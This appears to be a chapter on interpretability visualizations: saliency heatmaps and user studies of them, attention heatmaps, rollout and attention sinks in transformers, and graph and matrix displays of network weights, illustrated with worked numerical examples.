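### Accepting wrong predictions

More often, someone sees a prediction together with its heatmap and has to decide whether to believe it. In one task, Kim and colleagues showed participants photographs of birds with Grad-CAM maps and asked whether the classifier's prediction was correct. They left out the names of the species so that participants had to rely on the maps. Participants believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

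The maps thus helped people very little in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, and people accept 72.4 per cent of its correct predictions and reject 32.8 per cent of its wrong ones, their verdicts will be right in 0.8 × 72.4 + 0.2 × 32.8 = 64.5 per cent of cases. If they accepted every prediction without looking at the maps, they would be right 80 per cent of the time.

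Kim and colleagues also showed participants four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species. They had to choose the map for the correct species and, separately, the map for the species the classifier had predicted. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time in each task.

| Question | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
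| Which species did the classifier predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the classifier was wrong, participants could still identify its prediction about half the time, but they were no better than chance at finding the correct species. The maps contain some information about what the classifier favours but little more about what is in the photograph, so people who use them to judge the image tend to repeat the classifier's mistake.

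Chance is a weak standard of comparison, as Müller points out, because real users normally see the name of the predicted class. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a stronger one. They showed 320 people an image, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

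- a Grad-CAM map
- a map made by extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label
- a map from a program that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier treated as most similar

The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly. Another third were ordinary images it had mislabelled, and the rest were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The table shows how often participants were right.

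| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made no significant difference. Similar images helped more than Grad-CAM, probably because they let people see that the photograph didn't look like the predicted class. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and similar images both made people do significantly worse. Few people can tell similar breeds apart, and on the adversarial dog images, any added explanation tended to make them agree with the wrong label. Two thirds of the images had wrong labels, so someone who rejected every label would have been right more often than any of the groups were on dogs.

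Such a high share of errors is unusual, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unaltered images by how often each kind occurs in practice. For ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts a label when the classifier is confident enough was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence scores were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people who also saw heatmaps did about 6 to 8 percentage points better than the rule. The heatmaps that gave this improvement included the maps of prominent objects, which contain no information about the classifier. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing people's eyes to the main object rather than from explaining the prediction.

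Even people familiar with the methods did worse with Grad-CAM than with similar images. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 per cent of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 77 per cent of the time. With so few people, this result is only suggestive.

### Why a wrong label can have a convincing heatmap

People accept wrong labels partly because the heatmap often colours the main object whether the label is right or wrong. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in vision-language models, which score how well a text matches an image. If someone asks for a "cat" map of a photograph that contains only a dog, the map may highlight the dog.

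These models turn both the text and the image into embeddings and compare them. The embeddings for "cat" and "dog" point in partly the same direction, because the two words have much in common. Many heatmap methods are linear in the text embedding, at least approximately, so the map splits into two parts:

"cat" map = cos θ × "dog" map + remainder

Here θ is the angle between the two text embeddings. A cosine of 0 would mean they share no direction, and 1 that they are identical. Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names. The average was 0.59 and the lowest was about 0.10, so the map for every wrong label contains part of the map for the right one. If the rest of the wrong label's map is small and the program rescales each map to its own maximum, the two maps look almost the same.

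To correct this, Bilgiç and colleagues remove from the text embedding whatever it shares with a list of other labels, then compute the map. The new map is less likely to highlight the dog for "cat". However, it explains a different quantity, since the model's score for "cat" still includes the shared part. If the dog raised that score, the original map correctly highlighted it, and the mistake was to read the map as a sign that the photograph contains a cat.

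### Finding a model's faults

The best argument for heatmaps is that they have exposed faults that accuracy figures did not reveal. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic example, an image classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. For some photographs of horses, heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a small line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse".

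The heatmap indicated where to look, and editing the photographs showed that the classifier used the tag. The tag was also an easy cue to find because it occupied its own small area, away from the horse, and clearly had nothing to do with horses.

Of the tasks in Müller's review, finding biases has the most consistent evidence in favour of heatmaps. Heatmaps made people more likely to report that a classifier relied on a false cue and better at predicting the errors this caused. In interviews, professional developers also described heatmaps as a good way to form and test ideas about what a model was using, though the interviews did not measure how many faults they found.

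Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They trained networks to depend on cues they had planted in the data, and tested whether explanations would reveal these cues to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues such as a blurred background, which don't look like a separate object. Heatmaps could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

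Müller nevertheless counts this work as partly favourable, because people who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, though they didn't reject it outright. When the model had other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data or randomized weights, participants tended to ignore the heatmaps and rely on the predicted labels.

Even a visible cue can be hard to interpret. Müller describes a 2018 experiment by Been Kim and colleagues in which the training images had captions written on them, and people could not always tell from the heatmaps whether the classifier used the caption or the object. Balayn and colleagues also observed that some developers stopped looking for faults too early, after finding one plausible fault in a few examples.

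These results are compatible. Heatmaps work well for revealing a cue that has its own place in the image and that the reader would recognize as irrelevant, such as a source tag or a snowy background. The heatmap can look normal when the cue is spread over the whole image or lies on the object itself. A suspicious patch is therefore a good reason for an engineer to investigate, but its absence doesn't show that the model is sound.

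Adding information about what the model detects in the coloured area could help people with the less obvious cues. Heatmaps with this added information were more useful than ordinary heatmaps in every study in Müller's review that compared the two. She cautions that researchers often design such experiments to show off their own new method, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

### How much an explanation could add

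A heatmap may fail to help people in a study because it is poor, because they misuse it, or because nothing could have helped them much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to separate these possibilities. They score each combination of decision and outcome, then estimate the best average score anyone could achieve with the available information.

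Their example is a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and ordering no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, which gives an average of 0.5. A doctor who could always tell who was ill would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so information can add at most 0.15. Guo and colleagues estimated from real hospital records and chest X-rays that perfect use of the available data would add about 0.12.

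A heatmap can't raise this limit. A program computes the heatmap from the input and the prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already has both learns nothing new from it. Heatmaps can help real people only because people overlook things or misjudge their importance. Guo and colleagues therefore also estimate how much of the possible gain doctors miss on their own. If doctors miss almost none of it, even an excellent explanation will appear to have no effect. The limit assumes that the data include everything the doctor knows, which may not hold if she has also examined the patient.

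They then measure the actual effect of an explanation by comparing people's decisions with and without it. The choice of comparison can change the result. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions, while Truss and colleagues cite one in which they did. Müller describes a review by Schemmer and colleagues that suggests how such disagreements can arise. In that review, people who saw a model's predictions and explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw only the predictions.

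## Attention heatmaps in transformers

The heatmaps so far came from extra calculations on a trained network. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes attention weights as part of its normal operation, and these can be drawn as a heatmap without gradients or a baseline. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call looking at these weights the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. It is much less clear how far the weights explain those decisions.

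### Reading one grid

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In every layer, several attention heads move information between the tokens. A head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies i's query with the key of every token j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns these scores into shares:

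weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ over m of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here q is a query, k is a key and d is the number of entries in each. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and the second token's scores (after division by √d) are 1.10 for the first token and 0.69 for itself. The exponentials of these scores are about 3 and 2, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions and passes the result to the second token.

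An attention head's heatmap has one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it. Every row adds up to 1, but a column can add up to much more if many tokens draw on that column's token. In models that write text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so every value above the diagonal is zero and the first row is always a 1 followed by zeros. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the first token therefore never receives information from any other token.

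Some heads have a pattern that is easy to recognize. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes such a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight there. Otherwise it puts the weight on a marker that opens every text. Its heatmap therefore has a bright first column, interrupted in the rows that follow an apostrophe. The heatmap doesn't show why the head's queries match those keys. Explaining that requires other methods, such as attribution graphs.

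Few people could look at every grid a model produces. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 grids for every text. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 grids. At one second per grid, viewing them all for a single prompt would take about four and a half hours.

The labels also become less reliable in later layers. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "cabinets" contains information from other words too, so a bright cell in that column no longer means the head is using the word "cabinets".

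### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema tried to trace the weights back to the original tokens with a method called attention rollout. It first averages the heads of each layer into one grid. Each layer of a transformer also adds a token's old vector to whatever the heads bring in (this is the skip connection mentioned earlier), and rollout represents this by averaging the grid with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

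A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

It then multiplies the adjusted grids of all layers together.

For example, take a model with two tokens and two layers:

| | Second row of attention | After averaging with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Layer 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.15, 0.85) |

The first row is (1, 0) in both layers and stays (1, 0) after averaging. Information from the first token can reach the second position by moving across in layer 2, which contributes 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, or by moving across in layer 1 and staying there, which contributes 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255. The total is 0.405. The second token's own share is 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, so the combined second row is (0.405, 0.595). The last layer alone gives (0.3, 0.7), which underestimates the first token's contribution.

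The result depends on giving the skip connection a weight of one half. Without the identity matrix, the same two layers give (0.72, 0.28), and the first token appears to dominate. In a real network, the old vector may be much larger or smaller than what the heads add to it. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the other computations in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the vectors change.

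Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer. The model read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a marker for unknown words and recorded the change in the prediction. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout.

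Another test, on a larger model that judged whether film reviews were positive, compared attention with gradients instead. Rollout scored 0.13, a negligible improvement on the 0.09 for the last layer's attention. The strong result may therefore be due largely to the small model and simple task.

Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in models that generate text from left to right. If the second token's attention weight on itself were 0.7 in each of 12 layers, rollout would assign only 0.85¹², or 14 per cent, of that token's row to the token itself. The rest would go to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

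Rollout is also limited because it doesn't depend on the output being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes about image classifiers. Unlike Grad-CAM, rollout gives the same map for every class.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of their models were BiLSTMs rather than transformers. A BiLSTM processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, so its heatmap has only one row.

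In one experiment, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. In another, it searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. Both experiments often left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and an alternative highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 (clearly negative) both times.

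"Attention is not Explanation" also compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37 in the BiLSTM and about 0.65 in a simpler model that handled each word separately. This difference may explain why shuffling the weights had so little effect. A BiLSTM's vector for "was" can contain information from the whole review, so if the vectors for "was" and "waste" both indicate a negative review, moving the weight from one to the other hardly changes the prediction.

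In some cases, changing the attention weights did change the prediction. This happened when a model found diabetes in a patient's hospital notes, probably because a few words were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had inserted new ones separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

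They ran four tests of their own:

- They gave every word the same weight. On two collections of news texts, the models did almost as well as before, so those collections can't show whether useful attention explains anything.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For film reviews from another collection, SST, they varied little. For patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights there less remarkable.
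- They trained a second model to copy the first model's predictions while using different weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as those that Jain and Wallace had inserted by hand.
- They gave fixed weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it learned the task.

The table shows the F1 scores from the last test. They combine the share of positive cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and the best possible score is 1.

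| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copy with different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on all four tasks, and the copy's weights were much worse on three of them. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful for diagnosing diabetes in general without being the reason for a particular prediction, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

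Jain and Wallace's warning holds up on that narrower question. Even under the stricter conditions of the third test, a model with quite different attention weights made nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They consider attention more defensible as a plausible explanation, and people would have to judge its plausibility.

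Later work found that the result depends on the task and on training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the copying method failed to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative weights were harder to find when the model had also learned to fill in missing words. The 2019 experiments used models with one layer of attention, so their results don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many.

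### Bright cells with small values

In a transformer, an attention head's output is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long, but its cell is far darker in a heatmap where brighter cells mean higher weights.

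Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's attention heads put large weights on a marker that separates passages of text. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 texts from Wikipedia and measured the vectors as well as the weights. For the separator, the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors (the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69), and its actual contribution was small despite its bright column in the heatmap. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

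"Attention is Not Only a Weight" recommends drawing the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. In a translation model, these lengths also showed more accurately which German word corresponded to which English one. The correction is easy to make, and there is little reason to omit it when the value vectors are available. The lengths still don't show whether a contribution raised or lowered the score of a particular output.

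### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention despite having little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other common language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads.

A widely discussed explanation for the weight on the opening marker is that softmax forces each row to add up to 1. When there is no apostrophe for the apostrophe head to act on, its weight must still go somewhere. Barbero and colleagues found that the opening marker has the shortest value vector in that head, so weight placed there changes the other tokens very little.

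Barbero and colleagues measured how common attention sinks are in the Llama 3.1 family by counting the heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. They argue that sinks stop large models from mixing their tokens too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the beginning-of-sequence token than with it.

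A sink can therefore be important to the model even though its content is not. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, and removing it after training raised the prediction error (the loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. The bright first column still doesn't show that the model based its answer on the first word.

Attention sinks also make the rest of the heatmap hard to read. If the first of 100 tokens gets 0.8, the other 99 share 0.2 and look almost black. Deleting the first column and rescaling the rows makes the remaining pattern visible but can exaggerate it. For example, a row of (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) becomes (0.75, 0.25), so a nearly idle head appears to attend strongly to one token.

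Deleting the first column doesn't always remove the sink. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on punctuation and language tags in a multilingual translation model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sink can move from one step to the next in language models that refine a whole text over several steps. Some newer transformers have a gate that can scale down a head's output, and Su and colleagues list this gating as one way to reduce sinks.

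### Heatmaps for vision-language models

Many vision-language models turn each small area of an image into a token and place these tokens in the same sequence as the words of a question. To draw a heatmap, a researcher takes the attention weights from the question's tokens to the image tokens and lays them over the image. People often read the heatmap as showing which parts of the image the model used.

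In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this reading on ten models, using images in which the location of the object in question was known. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread equally over all image tokens. In seven of the models, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image, although there were usually fewer than five of them.

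Their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. To test whether this was the cause, Zhang and colleagues copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens in four of the models. Those tokens then drew 91 to 97 per cent of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they drew at most 9 per cent.

They then removed the shared direction from the sinks' keys. Before the change, the brightest image token in the heatmap was never on the object in these four models. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the freed attention went back to the text sink. The sinks had held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output, because their values were small.

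This matters for programs that use the heatmap to decide which part of a picture to enlarge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected area missed the object 78 per cent of the time with the original map and 10 per cent of the time with the corrected one.

The correction is not safe for every model. In Gemma-4, most layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the text sink is often out of reach and image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens have values of ordinary size, and removing the sinks changed the model's output far more than it did in the other four models and did not clear up the map. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work arguing that the sink on the first token contains information about the whole input. It is worth checking whether the output changes without a bright spot before deleting it as meaningless.

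A heatmap also depends on the choice of layer and head. *SAGE* (2026) compared maps for different prompts about the same image. The bright areas changed with the prompt in the middle layers but tended to stay the same in early and late layers. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that a few heads were enough to locate an object described in words.

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) also switched such heads off. In its examples, the average map of the 20 most relevant heads highlighted the right object. Without those heads, the highlight largely disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place. This is stronger evidence than a bright patch alone because it shows that the model needed those heads to find the object.

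## Showing architecture and weights as graphs and matrices

Unlike attention weights, which change with every input, a network's architecture and parameters stay the same once training ends. Drawing them requires no input, baseline or attribution rule. A drawing of a small enough model can show its entire computation, but even a fully accurate drawing of a deep network can explain very little.

### Turning thousands of operations into a diagram

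TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning, represents a model as a dataflow graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and each line is an array of numbers passed from one operation to the next. A network of moderate size can have thousands of nodes, because the graph also includes the operations that set starting values, log data and compute gradients for training. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes the part of TensorBoard that draws these graphs. Standard graph-drawing software had produced a cluttered picture even for the linear model that most beginners try first.

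The program makes several changes before it draws anything:

1. It sets aside constants and logging operations. Each of these connects to only one other operation, so removing it doesn't break any path between the rest.
2. It groups operations by name. Programmers can name operations the way they name files in folders, such as "layer1/weights" and "layer1/add". Everything under "layer1" goes into one box, which the reader can click to open.
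3. It merges all the lines between two groups into one. It also arranges the inside of each group separately, so opening a box leaves the rest of the diagram stable.
4. It moves operations that connect to almost everything, such as those for gradients and for saving the model, to the side. A small icon marks each missing link.
5. It gives the same colour to groups with the same internal structure, so repeated layers stand out.

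For example, a network with ten layers of 20 operations each has 200 nodes. Grouping them by layer leaves ten boxes in a row, joined by nine lines. If the gradient operations stayed in the main diagram, they would add ten more lines, most of them running past other boxes.

The programmer, rather than the network's behavior, determines the groups. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues found that many users kept renaming operations until the diagram matched their idea of the model, especially before showing it to others. One user valued the diagram for checking that layers of code had produced the intended network. This feedback came from a questionnaire within Google, a mailing list and online articles. It shows that people found the diagrams useful, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the diagrams helped them find.

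This approach works less well for larger models. According to Google Research's *Model Explorer*, which describes a later tool inspired by TensorBoard, the time needed to lay out a graph rises dramatically with the number of nodes, and sometimes the layout fails completely. The newer tool therefore starts with the outermost groups. It can also read the grouping from other common libraries as well as TensorFlow.

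An architecture diagram leaves out everything the model has learned, so it is the same before and after training. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) excludes two tools from its survey of data-related visualization because they don't involve any data. One draws convolutional networks for publication, and the other charts how architectures have evolved. In TensorBoard, two layers of the same colour perform the same operations but may have entirely different weights.

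### Weights as lines and as cells

To show what a network has learned, a diagram has to include its weights. Node-link diagrams usually show each weight as a line, with width for size and colour for sign. The OR network has six lines of equal width. If red means positive and blue means negative, the line from h2 to the output is blue and the other five are red.

Such diagrams often omit the biases. Here, h1 and h2 receive the same two red lines and differ on the input side only in their biases. A reader who saw only the lines would conclude that h1 and h2 always have the same activation, so their contributions cancel and the output is always 0.

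A matrix has room for the biases. In this one, each row is a unit that receives numbers and each column is a source:

| | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | | | −1 |
| Output | | | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Colouring the cells turns the matrix into a heatmap of parameters. An older form, the Hinton diagram, puts a square in each cell. The area of the square shows the weight's magnitude, and white or black shows its sign. Area is harder to judge than length, but a Hinton diagram works in black and white, and small weights nearly disappear.

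A route through the network is easier to trace in a node-link diagram than in a matrix. In the diagram, the route from x1 through h2 to the output is two connected lines. In the matrix, a reader goes down the x1 column to the h2 row, then finds the h2 column and goes down it to the output row.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested this trade-off with 36 people. Participants did seven tasks, such as estimating the number of links, finding the node with the most links and finding a path between two nodes, on graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes, each size at three densities. Matrices were better for most tasks once a graph had more than 20 nodes. Node-link diagrams kept their advantage only for finding paths.

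This favours matrices for most neural networks, because their many connections would appear as a tangle of crossing lines in a node-link diagram, while a matrix has no lines to cross. However, none of the seven tasks involved judging the size or sign of a weight. In a fully connected layer, every possible link exists, so the links differ only in the size and sign of their weights.

Both displays can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, and reordering them rearranges the rows and columns of a matrix, so blocks of colour may appear or vanish. The sizes of the weights are partly arbitrary too. Multiplying both weights into h1 by 10 makes its ReLU output ten times as large, and dividing its output weight by 10 cancels the increase, so the network's output is the same for every input. In the graph, however, two lines become ten times as thick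 and a third becomes a tenth as thick.

### Garson's and Olden's summaries

When a network has many hidden units, people often want one number per input variable instead of a picture of every weight. Two such summaries are common, especially in ecology, and they give completely different results for the OR network.

Garson proposed the first in 1991. It ignores signs. Each hidden unit's output weight is a quantity to share out among the inputs, in proportion to the size of their weights into that unit:

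importance of i = Σ over hidden units j of |vⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + …)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from j to the output. In the OR network, each input gets half of |1| from h1 and half of |−1| from h2, for a total of 1. Dividing by the sum over both inputs, which is 2, gives each input 50 per cent.

Olden and his colleagues kept the signs and simply added up the products along each route:

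importance of i = Σ over hidden units j of wᵢⱼ × vⱼ

For x1, this is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and x2 also gets 0. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared several such summaries on simulated data in which they knew how much each variable mattered, and their own summary did best. That result doesn't apply to a network whose hidden units partly cancel each other out.

Olden's sum is the slope the network would have if every ReLU passed its input through unchanged. In the OR network, this happens when the inputs add up to more than 1, so the zeros are correct on the plateau but wrong where the output is still rising towards it. Garson's percentages correctly show that the inputs matter equally, but they would be the same if both inputs lowered the output.

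Neither summary uses the biases, so neither shows that the output levels off, or where. If the bias of h2 were −3 instead of −1, h2 would stay at 0 for all four rows of the truth table. The output for (1, 1) would be 2, so the network would add its inputs instead of computing OR. Garson's summary would still give 50 and 50 per cent, and Olden's 0 and 0.

### When the display is the model

Some models have few parameters, each with a fixed meaning, so a picture can show them all. The simplest is a linear model, which has one coefficient per variable. A bar chart or a single row of coloured cells shows the whole model except the constant.

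The colours still depend on the units of each variable. If a model adds 0.02 to a risk score for each year of age, the coefficient is 0.02 with age in years and 0.2 with age in decades. The predictions are the same, but the colour in the second case represents a value ten times as large. Many charts therefore show each coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its variable, which gives the effect of a typical difference between people.

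An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, and some versions add a term for selected pairs of variables:

output = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Each curve fits in a small chart. Each pair term is a heatmap, with one variable along each side and colour showing how much the combination adds. Unlike a saliency heatmap, it is the same for every case. To predict a case by hand, a reader looks up one value in each chart and adds them up.

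*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a chart for asthma exposed a problem in an additive model for pneumonia, which had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent high-risk patients home.

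The heatmaps for pairs need more care, because the same model can have several. Here are two additive versions of OR for inputs of 0 and 1:

| | Constant | Added by x1 when 0, 1 | Added by x2 when 0, 1 | Pair heatmap at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Second version | 0.75 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 |

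Both give the right output in all four cases. The first heatmap has one coloured cell, which corrects for counting both inputs when one is enough. The second has a chessboard pattern and follows a common convention that every term must average zero along each variable, which moves as much as possible out of the heatmap and into the single-variable charts. A reader who doesn't know the convention may see an interaction in the heatmap that only reflects how the convention divides the output between the charts.

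### Arrows in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from rain to wet pavement means that the table for wet pavement has separate entries for rain and no rain. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values, so the graph and its tables fully define the model.

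The arrows may not show causes, though people easily read them that way. The model's probabilities may fit the opposite arrow just as well. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and the pavement is wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. The pavement is then wet on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41 per cent of days. The arrow can also run from wet pavement to rain, with a 66 per cent chance of rain when the pavement is wet and 5 per cent when it isn't. Both networks give the same probability for every combination of rain and wet pavement, even though wetting the pavement doesn't cause rain.

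Data can determine the direction of some arrows. If x1 and x2 are independent coin tosses and y is 1 when either of them is 1, the graph has arrows from x1 and x2 into y. Reversing both arrows would imply that x1 and x2 are independent once y is known, and they aren't. When y is 1, x1 is 1 in two cases out of three, but learning that x2 is 1 lowers this to one in two. Even here, reading the arrows as causes requires assuming that no unmeasured variable influences the ones in the graph.

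### A curve on every line

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, neural networks designed to suit a node-link diagram. Each line has a learned curve instead of the single number it would have in an ordinary network, and each unit only adds up its inputs, without applying a fixed function such as a ReLU. The diagram shows each curve as a small chart on its line and fades the lines that contribute little.

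The OR network fits this form with only three lines. Two straight ones carry x1 and x2 to a unit that adds them. The third, from that unit to the output, applies the curve ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum. When x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1, the curve rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. A reader can see the plateau and where it begins, which neither Garson's nor Olden's summary shows.

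The diagrams are readable only for small networks. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 curves between them, and a curve deep in the network is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what its input represents. *KAN* also reports that training was typically about ten times slower than for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

### Why single weights in a deep network say little

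In a linear model of patient risk, a weight might connect age to risk, but a weight in a deep network usually connects one unnamed unit to another. Its size means little to someone who doesn't know what those units respond to.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) tackled this problem in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by showing each weight next to pictures of what the units at both ends respond to. In a convolutional network, the weights between two channels form a small grid, such as 5 × 5, because they depend on position. A heatmap of this grid shows where the first channel's pattern must appear for the second channel to respond. An earlier article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), describes a car detector that has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of the grid and from a wheel detector in the lower part, so it responds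 to windows above wheels.

For units several layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along the routes between them and left out the non-linear functions. This makes distant connections visible, but it is the same kind of calculation as Olden's, and it gives a weight of 0 between each input and the output of the OR network.

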